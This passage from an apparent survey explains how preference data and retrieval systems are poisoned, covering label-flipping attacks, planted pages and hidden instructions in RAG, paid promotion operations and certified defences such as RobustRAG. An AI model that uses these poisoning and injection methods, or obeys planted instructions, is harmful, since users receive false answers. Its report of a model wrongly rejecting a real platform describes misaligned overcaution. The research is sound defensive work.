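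Flips are rarely spread evenly. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) attributes wrong labels to factors such as cognitive errors and social biases, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the probability of a flip depend on the comparison. When flip rates vary, a uniform correction can make the results worse. Suppose the overall flip rate is 20%, but annotators favor long responses so strongly that they flip 60% of the comparisons in which the better response is short. A short response that should win 90% of the time then wins only 42%. Correcting for a 20% flip rate lowers this to 37%, which is further from the true 90%.

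An adversary can deliberately concentrate wrong labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies an attacker who changes only the labels, with as little effort as possible. Guarantees against deliberate changes to preference data are still weak. Ghitu and Wicker split a public set of comparisons into 20 parts and trained three small language models on them with DPO. The table gives the range across the three models for a plain vote and for Rezaei and colleagues' run-off.

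| Comparisons changed | First token certified, plain vote | First token certified, run-off | Tokens certified in a row, plain vote | Tokens certified in a row, run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86–95% | 100% | 5.8–6.3 | 8.0–8.3 |
| 5 | 45–70% | 91–96% | 1.3–2.1 | 3.2–4.5 |
| 9 | 10–46% | 42–62% | 0.3–0.5 | 0.8–1.3 |

Even with a run-off, the guarantee covers only about eight tokens, or roughly half a dozen words, when one comparison is changed. Text is hard to certify because a model continues from what it has already written, so one changed token can alter everything after it. Ruling out one particular harmful continuation is easier than ruling out every change. Plain voting certified 20 to 25 tokens against such a continuation when one comparison was changed, and 8 to 9 tokens when nine were changed.

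The same 20-part vote did much better against an actual attack. Ghitu and Wicker manipulated 10% of the comparisons to make models insert a chosen name, such as Tesla or Starbucks, into their responses. The attack succeeded 1% to 49% of the time against models trained on all the data, and at most 6% of the time against the vote. No certificate covers an attack of this size, because 20 models can guarantee an answer against at most ten changes. A different attack that manipulates the same number of comparisons might succeed more often.

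## What happens when later questions depend on earlier answers?

Suppose a system has to find out where the architect of a town hall was born. It looks up the architect's name, then that person's birthplace. The architect was Smith, who was born in Leeds, but the first page wrongly names Jones, who was born in York. The system looks up Jones, finds an accurate page and answers York. Reading more pages about Jones doesn't help, because they all correctly give York.

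The way a system divides its lookups between the steps therefore affects how many corrupted pages it can tolerate. With ten lookups, it could read one page for the name and nine for the birthplace, but then a single wrong page can change the answer. If it reads five pages for each step and takes a majority both times, the answer survives any two altered pages, assuming that the pages originally agree. With ten agreeing pages on a single question, the answer would survive four.

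Longer chains are more fragile because an adversary can concentrate on one step. When d steps share the lookups equally, the adversary needs to corrupt only about half of one step's lookups, or 1/(2d) of the total. That is 5% for ten steps and 0.5% for 100 steps, even if all the uncorrupted sources agree.

### Counting errors level by level

To define robustness for such tasks, Chen and colleagues sort the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from earlier levels. They then describe what an adversary may do:

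1. Take the correct answers to the first level's questions and alter some of them.
2. Work out the second level's questions from the altered answers, and answer these new questions correctly.
3. Alter some of those answers too, and continue in the same way to the last level.

A list of answers is ε-close to the true one if the adversary has altered at most εℓ of them, where ℓ is the number of questions across all levels. The task is ε-robust if every ε-close list leads to the right conclusion. When no question depends on an earlier answer, this definition is the same as the simpler one for fixed questions.

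In the lookup with one page for the name and nine for the birthplace, changing Smith to Jones counts as one alteration out of ten. The nine pages about Jones don't count as alterations, because they correctly answer the questions the system actually asked. The task therefore tolerates no errors and is not 0.1-robust. If we simply compared the final list with the original, all ten entries would differ, and changing the conclusion would seem to require altering five of the nine birthplace pages. We would wrongly conclude that the task tolerates four errors.

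Spot checks can miss this kind of error too. A checker who picks one of the nine pages will confirm that Jones was born in York. To catch the mistake, the checker also has to examine the earlier answers that led the system to look up Jones.

### Trees of votes

Voting at every stage can stop random errors from building up. In a tree of three-way votes, each round takes the answers in groups of three and passes on each group's winner, until one answer remains. The inputs to the first round are called leaves, and a tree with d rounds has 3ᵈ of them.

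If each leaf is wrong independently with probability p, a group's majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is less than p whenever p is below one half, so the error shrinks at every level. An error rate of 40% falls to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10% and then 2.8% over five levels.

An adversary can do much more with the same number of errors. It can flip the final vote by flipping only two of the three answers below it, and each of those by flipping two of the three below that. Even if all the leaves were originally right, 2ᵈ well-placed errors are enough.

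| Rounds | Leaves | Errors an adversary needs | Share of leaves | Errors needed in one flat vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 2 |
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 13% | 122 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 1.7% | 29,525 |

A ten-round tree almost never fails when 40% of its leaves are wrong at random, but an adversary can defeat it by corrupting fewer than 2% of them. A single vote over all the leaves handles both kinds of error better. With 243 leaves that are each wrong 40% of the time, the single vote fails less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a tree with the same leaves.

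The tree does save some reading, because the third member of a group doesn't matter if the first two agree. *Improved bounds for the randomized decision tree complexity of recursive majority* (Magniez, Nayak and colleagues, 2013) gives a method that always finds the right result and reads, on average, at most about 17,000 of the 59,049 leaves in a ten-round tree.

A flat vote is possible only if every input answers the same question. In a chain of different steps, each step depends on the previous result, so the voting has to happen along the way.

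### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The idea of voting at every stage goes back to John von Neumann, who wanted to know how a machine could carry out a long computation when its parts sometimes fail. His 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, give the example of a memory cell that stores a bit by repeatedly copying it. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping the bit, the bit is right only about 57% of the time after 100 copies, and this falls toward 50% as the copying continues.

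His remedy was to run three copies of each stage and take a majority vote on their outputs. The parts that count the votes can fail too. If they do so with probability f, and each copy is wrong with probability p, the result is wrong with probability

f + (1 − 2f)(3p² − 2p³).

The error can no longer fall to zero, because the last part may fail whatever happened before it. But if f is below 1/6 and p starts below one half, the error stabilizes, at about 11% for f = 8%. If f is 1/6 or more, repeated voting drives the error towards one half.

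This calculation assumes that the three inputs to a vote would be identical if nothing had gone wrong. But the parts that do the computing may receive inputs that are supposed to differ, and then the error probabilities can add up. Allowing for this, von Neumann proved that the construction works if parts fail less than 0.73% of the time. The number of parts roughly triples with each extra step in the longest chain, so a chain of 20 steps needs about 3.5 billion parts. He called this impractical and proposed sending each signal along a bundle of wires instead. The machine repeatedly shuffles the wires and takes votes among groups of three. The shuffling is meant to keep errors within a group independent.

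Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023) report in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* that the bundle design multiplies the number of parts only by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the computation's size. They also list later improvements to the tolerable failure rate for formulas, which are circuits where each part sends its output to only one other part. Hajek and Weller raised the proven limit for three-way votes from 0.73% to 1/6 (about 17%). Evans and Schulman extended the result to larger votes, with limits of about 23% for five inputs and 27% for seven. For formulas built only from two-input NAND parts, Evans and Pippenger found a limit of about 8.9%.

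Computing reliably with faulty parts also takes more time, because the circuit needs more layers. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, explains a bound by Evans and Schulman on the number of layers. If three-input parts fail 10% of the time, a circuit with many inputs needs about 1.7 times the minimum number of layers for perfect parts. If they fail more than about 21% of the time, no circuit made of them can reliably compute a function that depends on many inputs.

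In most AI systems, ordinary software counts the votes and almost never miscounts, so the limit for random errors is closer to 1/2 than to 1/6. Von Neumann's limits are more relevant when a language model combines the answers, for example by summarising what other models wrote.

### How errors grow in a chain

Without votes or corrections, a chain of t steps, each with probability p of being correct, succeeds with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to work out how long a task a model can complete. The chance of success falls to s after about ln s / ln p steps. It reaches 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy allows a much longer task.

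Real models can do worse than this formula suggests, because their accuracy may fall as the task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. When they answered without reasoning first, most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

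To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with sets containing a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, and this happened with larger models too. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. The best of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

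### A million steps without an error

Another way to keep old mistakes from causing new ones is to hide the history. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, works as follows:

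1. Ask a model for one move only. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the new position.
2. Discard any response that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such responses are more often wrong.
3. Keep asking until one answer has three more votes than any other, then give the new position to the next model call.

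Suppose each response is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong responses agree. The right answer is then the first to lead by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The next table uses an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly what Meyerson and colleagues found for responses of normal length.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
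|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

A task 1,000 times as long would need a lead of only four for the same chance of success. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Even if one response in ten were wrong, a lead of eight would give about a 98% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle.

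MAKER solved the puzzle without a wrong move. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length, which saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models considered. The run took at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million calls, and few moves needed many more. Asking for more moves per call would have cost far more, because long answers seldom match exactly. By the researchers' formula, if a model gets 1% of moves wrong, asking for 1,000 moves at a time costs over 10,000 times as much as asking for one at a time.

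The errors were not fully independent. One move took 18 votes to settle. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers the researchers reproduce for this move, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. The first two votes were also both wrong more often than expected by chance, although discarding suspicious responses made this rarer. If the model had been more likely to make this mistake than to answer correctly on even one move, voting would probably have chosen the wrong move, and requiring a larger lead would have made that even more likely.

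MAKER's reliability also depends on having no adversary. Three corrupted votes on the same move, about a millionth of all votes, are enough to put an error into the solution. The system withstands a much higher rate of random errors because three of them almost never occur on the same move.

### Tasks that do not split so neatly

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The strategy was in the prompt, every move had one right answer, and a short list of disks contained all the information the next call needed. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes the task as executing a known plan in its summary, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025). Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether language models could be reliable over many steps.

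Many tasks lack these features. Someone investigating why a company failed doesn't know at the start how many steps there will be, and two good investigators may choose different next questions. Voting on exact answers is of little use there, because different answers can both be reasonable. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't feasibly be split into small enough steps. In a preliminary experiment, they let models split each problem themselves, voting on how to divide it. With enough votes, this system got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of six-digit ones, but multiplication, unlike the company investigation, has a single right answer.

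The puzzle also needed no outside information, whereas the search for the architect's birthplace does. If a thousand model calls read the same false page, they will probably all name Jones. Voting at that step helps only if the votes draw on sources that do not share the error.

### Finding the first mistake

An agent that can't divide its work this way has to notice its mistakes before they spread. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes how small errors and noisy tool results feed into later decisions. Asking the agent to review its own work can make this worse, because repeated reviews may entrench an early bias.

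Finding where a long run went wrong is also difficult. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge the individual steps of agents that use tools. On the longest quarter of runs, the models' accuracy fell more at locating the first error than at judging steps. The first error is often the most important to find, since the steps after it may be sound responses to a false premise.

More capable models do not necessarily fix a larger share of their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes a 2025 comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors without outside help. The strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its errors, perhaps because they were on harder questions. It still had far fewer errors left. According to the survey, researchers have put much more effort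 into adding agents than into helping each agent correct itself, although self-correction is the harder unsolved problem.

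## Can a few false pages become most of what a model reads?

A system that answers from web pages can reason correctly and still be wrong because the pages are false. Guarantees for such systems usually assume that most of the retrieved pages are sound. For example, *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter removes every planted page if fewer than half of the retrieved pages are planted and certain other conditions hold.

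This assumption can fail because search engines pick the pages that best match the question. Someone who wants to corrupt one answer needs only a few false pages that match it well, just as ten altered training records were enough in the phone-number example. The assumption would be safe if search engines picked pages at random. If 1% of a collection is false, the chance that at least half of ten random pages are false is about one in 40 million.

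### Five texts among millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this on RAG systems in *PoisonedRAG*. They took 100 factual questions from each of three datasets. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and added five texts supporting it to the collection. The retriever then passed the five best matches to the model. The table gives the results for PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, when the attacker could neither read the collection nor query the retriever or the model.

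| Collection | Texts in the collection | Planted share of the collection, per question | Planted share of the retrieved texts | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 1 in 540,000 | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 1 in 1 million | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 1 in 1.8 million | 89% | 91% |

A larger collection offered almost no protection. Among 21 million Wikipedia passages, five planted texts per question still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. Limiting the share of bad texts in the whole collection is therefore of little use, because a 10% limit would allow about 270,000 bad texts in even the smallest of these collections, and five per question were enough. The error fraction has to be measured over the pages that reach the model.

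The planted texts succeeded partly because they made up nearly everything the system retrieved. Zou and colleagues found that the attack worked less often when the system retrieved more texts than the attacker had planted. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), these attacks work only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer.

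False pages can win a majority vote even when most of the retrieved pages are accurate. Suppose a system retrieves ten pages about the duchy of Châtellerault. Three give the correct date of 1515, three are accurate but don't mention the date, and four planted pages give 1492. The wrong date wins by four votes to three. Retrieving more pages helps if they contain the right date, but for an obscure question there may be no more such pages to find.

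### Newer models and smaller minorities

More recent models vary a lot in how easily planted pages mislead them. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or three of ten search results with pages promoting a chosen product or service, then measured how often the models' answers recommended the promoted product or service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%.

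| Planted material | Results replaced | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false statements | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False claim in the search snippet only | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Source posing as an institution | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Sources that seem to agree independently | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Sources that cite one another | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

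In the last two rows, three false pages out of ten were often enough, probably because genuine pages seldom contradict a claim about a product they don't mention.

A model that resists one kind of false claim may accept another. When the planted pages recommended a made-up add-on for an AI agent, GPT-5.4-mini told the user to install it in 17 of 18 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 did so in 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but it was overcautious in a related test without planted pages, where it wrongly rejected a real agent platform or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases.

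### Planted instructions

A false statement gives the model bad evidence, which it can weigh against other evidence. A planted instruction tells the model what to answer. If a system answers from each page separately and then takes a vote, a page with an instruction controls at most one vote. But if the model reads all ten pages together, an instruction on one page could determine the answer. The margin is then one, even if the other nine pages are sound and agree.

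Such instructions often worked on older models. Zou and colleagues used them as a comparison for their own attack, again with five planted texts per question, and PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 62% to 93% of the time. In the 2026 tests by Chen, Ren and colleagues, hidden instructions on one page in ten succeeded in only 2 of 572 cases, while false statements hidden in the same way succeeded in 14. The researchers suggest that safety training teaches models to recognise and refuse explicit commands, which false evidence doesn't contain.

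These results are encouraging, but they don't establish a safety margin, because the researchers tested a fixed set of hidden texts. An adversary who adapts the wording to a particular model may do better.

### One altered page

An attacker may not need to create a new page, because many of the pages that AI systems rely on accept contributions from anyone. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, the searches kept returning the same forum threads and videos, so running many searches may not dilute a single bad page. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions.

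The researchers simulated an attack on three open-source agents running GPT-4o-mini, without changing anything on the live web. They added about 13 words promoting a fictitious product or business to the search snippet of the user-written page that recurred most often. The altered snippet reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the fictitious product or business. That share was still 30% to 53% when the agents received whole discussion threads, of which the planted text made up at most 4%.

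The subject also mattered. Agents readily mentioned a fictitious roadside-assistance company but often left out a fictitious cryptocurrency. In a separate test on 460 questions about medical supplements, altering one page led the agent to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. Commercial agents may differ in how exposed they are, since user-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research.

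Agents that analyse data face a similar risk. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), one fabricated dataset competed with an existing one. The only evidence for the fabricated data was an unsupported description file. In about half of the runs, the agent reported the false findings without any caveat. The rate was 62% for Gemini, 55% for Claude and 31% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some agents also questioned the methods behind the existing dataset.

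### False claims on the live web

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) also tested working search assistants in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They published articles about a concept they had invented, then questioned ten AI search services daily. Eight cited the articles within a week. Once a service had cited one, 63% of its later responses on the subject cited the articles and 32% repeated invented details. The researchers also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a fictitious research method. The firm published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and within an hour of those posts the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one and repeated its invented details.

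Some firms sell "generative engine optimisation" to get clients into AI answers. In March 2026, a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast showed that within days one of these services got major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the broadcast in *GEOHunter* and map one large promotional operation. They linked 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms and attributed 466,357 promotional articles to the 1,985 accounts they analysed. Many accounts posed as news outlets or experts, although the median account on the video platform Bilibili had nine followers. One headline template appeared 751 times on 215 accounts.

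Between 4.5% and 20% of the pages that nine American and Chinese assistants cited came from this operation. The lower figure counts only pages by known accounts, and the higher figure also includes genuine coverage of the clients. The share was much larger for some questions. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it repeated the operation's slogan about "one king and four queens" in two of three runs. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the promoted brand or the slogan in their titles.

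Across eight assistants, answers named the operation's clients 52% of the time, compared with 68% for leading brands in the same categories. Some clients also have independent coverage, so these figures don't show how many of the mentions the articles caused. Not every paid article is false, but paid articles can outnumber other evidence just as false ones can.

Chatbots also recommend fraudulent shops. In *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, Landymore (2026) reports a test by the company Podqi covering about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as ones impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned the shopper against it.

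Chatbots have done better with well-known political falsehoods. The broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested them on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026) that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. One possible reason the chatbots did well is that prominent falsehoods attract rebuttals, so a search finds sound pages that address the claim, which it wouldn't for a newly invented product.

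### Counting cheap identities

In 2002, in work on computer networks, John Douceur gave the name "Sybil attack" to this problem: if one person can create any number of identities, counting identities doesn't limit that person's influence. A vote over ten pages or accounts may tolerate four false ones, but this offers little protection if an attacker can easily add a fifth. Liu and colleagues tried to register and post on 22 publishing platforms and found low or medium barriers to both on 15 of them.

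Language models seem to discount copies of the same source, but not planted sources that look different from one another. Chen, Ren and colleagues found that showing Gemini 3 Flash several copies of one source had almost no effect. Adding different-looking sources instead raised the attack's success rate from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. The position of the planted pages in the search results made no significant difference.

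A system can make false majorities more expensive by counting something that is harder to multiply, but each option has a weakness:

- **Established domains.** Registering a new domain is easy, whereas building a reputation takes time. But an established domain vouches for a claim only if its owner controls what appears there. Reddit is hard to replace and easy to post on.
- **Independent publishers.** A publisher with its own staff and reputation is harder to fake than a website. Separate domains don't prove independence, though. Most of the assistants that Tang and colleagues tested reached the operation's articles mainly through copies on other sites.
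- **Verified people.** Identity checks can limit each person to one account, but people can rent theirs out. The $14 purchase included posts on one platform that requires real-name identification and another that requires an established following.

If each independent publisher has one vote, an attacker must corrupt four publishers instead of four pages to reverse an eight-to-two result like the earlier one. Whether most votes are honest still depends on what it costs to corrupt four publishers and how much the answer is worth to the attacker. The answer might be worth a few hundred dollars for a brand of face cream, and much more for a drug or a share price.

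### How much search ranking helps

Search ranking makes the attacker's task harder, since a page that no search returns can't affect the answer. Liu and colleagues compared articles on platforms that AI search services often cite with similar articles elsewhere. In all five pairs, the article on the frequently cited platform appeared in AI answers first. On the other platforms, it took at least 20 posts for any to appear, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog went uncited for a week.

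Existing coverage of a topic also helps limit the influence of new pages. When Liu and colleagues wrote about a topic that people were already discussing, only three of the ten services cited their articles. After the first citation, 19% of responses cited the articles and 3.5% repeated their distinctive claims, far less than for the invented concept. Publishing more articles may not overcome this competition. Tang and colleagues found no relationship between how many articles promoted a client and how often assistants named it.

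The protection is uneven, however. On the most concentrated service that Liu and colleagues studied, 20 domains received 71% of the citations. This makes it harder to attack through an unknown website, but an attacker can also see where to post. For each service, between six and ten of the top ten domains accepted posts from ordinary users.

The method of retrieval matters too. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) rewrote accurate passages to contain errors and mixed them into a collection. Under keyword search, the attack never succeeded when 5% to 20% of the test examples were poisoned, and succeeded 1.1% of the time at 30%. Retrieval by numerical representations of meaning was more vulnerable. But the researchers did not design the passages to rank highly in a keyword search, or test stronger attacks like the one by Zou and colleagues. Re-ranking the results can also help,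 although in the *ProGRank* tests (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026), poisoned passages still reached the top 50 at a rate of around 30% on two datasets.

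## Can a system that reads web pages be guaranteed against bad ones?

For some questions, researchers can prove that one or two planted pages cannot change a system's answer. An ordinary RAG system has no such guarantee, because the model reads all its pages in one prompt and a single planted instruction may determine what it writes. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave the first guarantee of this kind, and researchers still compare newer defences with the ones it introduced.

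### Answering from each page separately

RobustRAG asks the model the same question once for each page, showing it only that page each time. If k′ of the k pages are bad, at most k′ of the k answers can be bad, whatever the pages contain. The system then has to combine the answers in a way that limits the effect of k′ bad ones.

The attacker in this analysis knows the question, the model and the defence. It can write k′ pages with any content and place them anywhere in the search results. The planted pages push the k′ lowest-ranked pages out of the top k, but the attacker can't change the pages that remain.

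For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. The certificate for added votes applies, with the lead counted over the remaining sound pages.

Xiang and colleagues originally kept every page separate. Their latest version can also group neighbouring pages so that the model can combine what they contain. Bigger groups tend to give better answers but leave fewer answers to count. Ten pages in groups of three produce only four answers, and two planted pages can spoil half of them.

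### Combining answers in free text

Free text is harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One solution, keyword aggregation, counts words instead of whole answers:

1. Ask the model to answer from each page, or to reply "I don't know" if the page doesn't help.
2. Extract the informative words and phrases from each answer, and count each of them once per answer.
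3. Discard those that appear in too few answers. With ten useful answers, the default minimum is two.
4. Give the model the surviving words in alphabetical order, without the pages, and ask the question again.

Each planted page can add at most one to a word's count, so the attacker controls only the words whose counts are near the minimum. The attacker can therefore produce only a finite number of word lists, and the researchers try them all.

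Suppose one of ten pages about the duchy of Châtellerault is planted. The answers from the nine sound pages contain "1515" eight times, and "1492", "Bourbon" and "peerage" once each. The attacker can't remove "1515", and can't add an invented date such as 1600 because one page can't raise its count from zero to the minimum of two. The attacker can only repeat some, all or none of the other three words to bring them up to the minimum, which makes 2³, or eight, possible lists. If the model's responses to all eight contain 1515, the answer is certified. When more than 15 words are near the minimum, there are too many lists to try, and the question counts as uncertified.

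Keywords lose a lot of information when the answer is a paragraph. The second method, decoding aggregation, builds the response one token at a time:

1. Set aside the pages from which the model would probably answer "I don't know".
2. For each remaining page, get the model's probability for every possible next token.
3. Add up each token's probabilities across the pages.
4. If the leading token's total beats the runner-up's by more than a threshold η, write that token. Otherwise, write the token that the model would choose without any pages.
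5. Repeat until the response is finished.

A page adds between 0 and 1 to a token's total, so k′ planted pages can change a lead by at most k′. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set η to 0. A certificate then requires the right token to lead by more than k′ at every step.

The biography experiments also used a threshold of η = 4. With one planted page, a lead above 5 among the sound pages guarantees the leading token, and a lead of 3 or less guarantees the model's own choice. For leads in between, the attacker can choose between these two tokens but can't insert a third. The possible biographies therefore form a tree with at most two branches at each token, and the certificate is the score of the worst biography. With a high threshold, however, more of the text comes from the model's memory.

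### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test questions for which the right answer appears in every response that the attacker could cause. Xiang and colleagues measured it on 100 questions per dataset, using ten pages from Google Search and allowing for one planted page. For 50 biographies, they used a judge model's score out of 100. The table gives their results for a small open model and GPT-3.5, using voting for multiple-choice questions and keyword aggregation for the other tasks.

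| Test | Model | Undefended, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (RealtimeQA) | Llama 2 7B | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Multiple choice (RealtimeQA) | GPT-3.5 | 80% | 76% | 70% |
| Short answers (RealtimeQA) | Llama 2 7B | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers (RealtimeQA) | GPT-3.5 | 65% | 56% | 38% |
| Short answers (Natural Questions) | Llama 2 7B | 57% | 56% | 31% |
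| Short answers (Natural Questions) | GPT-3.5 | 59% | 54% | 37% |
| Biographies | Llama 2 7B | 72 | 62 | 46 |
| Biographies | GPT-3.5 | 77 | 59 | 24 |

The other open model, Mistral 7B, had a certified accuracy of 71% on multiple choice. All three models are old, and nobody seems to have published certified accuracy for current ones.

The defence only slightly reduced the open models' ordinary accuracy on most questions. The largest loss among these models was seven percentage points, for Mistral with decoding aggregation on RealtimeQA. Putting the pages in groups of three removed that loss but lowered the certified accuracy. GPT-3.5 lost up to nine points on short answers, and losses were larger on biographies.

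Certified accuracy is much lower for short answers than for multiple choice. One likely reason is that the final prompt lists the surviving words without their counts, so a word found in two answers looks as well supported as one found in eight.

A certified figure is a lower bound on accuracy, so real attacks may do less damage than it allows. With keyword aggregation, Mistral answered 71% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly without an attack and 72% under each of two known attacks, but only 38% had certificates. The best possible attack would leave accuracy somewhere between 38% and 72%. Tests against known attacks can't raise the lower bound. *GuardRAG* (October 2026), for example, evaluates its filter with established attack implementations, and a new attack might do more damage than any of them. Known attacks can still badly damage an undefended system. One planted page that repeated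 an instruction ten times cut Llama's accuracy on RealtimeQA from 61% to 1%.

The certified figures also depend on what the attacker can do. If the attacker alters an existing page instead of adding one, Mistral's certified accuracy falls from 71% to 59% on multiple choice, and from 26–38% to 13–28% on short answers. More than half of the multiple-choice questions still have certificates when three of the ten pages are planted, but none do when five are.

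Certified accuracy is a weaker measure than it sounds, for two reasons. First, a response counts as correct if it contains the right answer, even if it also contains a wrong one, so "1515 or 1492" would pass. Second, the researchers compute certificates from pages they assume to be sound, for questions whose answers they know. Certified accuracy therefore describes a system's performance on a test set, and someone who asks a new question doesn't receive a certificate with the answer. Multiple choice is an exception. The final tally shows the winning answer's lead, so the certificate for altered votes works for new questions too.

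### Keeping the largest consistent set of pages

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which pages to trust. The model then reads those pages in full, so it doesn't have to write a biography from a list of keywords.

1. Ask the model to answer from each page, and drop the pages for which it replies "I don't know".
2. Have a small model, trained to recognise contradictions, compare every pair of answers.
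3. Draw a graph in which each page is a point and a line joins every two pages whose answers contradict each other.
4. Find the largest set of pages with no lines between them. If several sets tie, take the one with the highest-ranked pages.
5. Give the model all the pages in this set and ask the question again.

If pages 1, 2 and 3 are consistent, and so are pages 1, 2 and 5, the system keeps the first set. This rule favours pages with a higher search ranking, which should be harder to plant. Finding the largest consistent set is slow when there are many pages, but with 20 pages a computer can check all of the roughly one million subsets in milliseconds.

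If the contradiction detector never errs and fewer than half of the pages are planted, the chosen set is exactly the set of honest pages. Shen and colleagues also prove a theorem for imperfect detectors. At most a fifth of the k pages may be planted, which leaves m honest ones. The detector must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest pages with probability below μ/m. It must miss a contradiction between an honest page and a planted one with probability below

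((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em),

where e is about 2.718, μ is a small constant below ½ and δ is a small constant below 1. The probability that a planted page enters the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as k grows.

With 15 pages, three of them planted, and μ = ¼, the detector can raise false alarms on about 2% of honest pairs and miss nearly a quarter of the real contradictions and still meet the theorem's conditions. But the guarantee is weak at this size, because the proof's upper bound on the failure probability of one step is 63%. Getting that bound below 1% takes 112 honest pages, and the detector can then raise false alarms on only 0.2% of pairs. As the number of pages grows, a detector with a fixed false alarm rate eventually stops meeting the theorem's conditions.

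The evidence for realistic numbers of pages comes from simulations. Shen and colleagues assumed false alarms on 5% of honest pairs and misses on 20% or 40% of the other pairs. Planted pages almost never entered the chosen set when there were at most about three among 10 pages, or seven among 20.

### Ten pages and fifty

For longer lists, Shen and colleagues' system samples two pages at a time, favouring highly ranked ones, and answers from each pair. After 20 draws, it looks for the largest consistent set of answers. If planted pages carry 10% of the total sampling weight, each pair has an 81% chance of containing none, and there is at least a 98% chance that at least half of the 20 pairs contain none.

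The next table shows how GPT-4o-mini did when one page contained a planted instruction to give a wrong answer. The 50-page rows use sampling. Figures are percentages of correct answers, except for biographies, which are scored out of 100.

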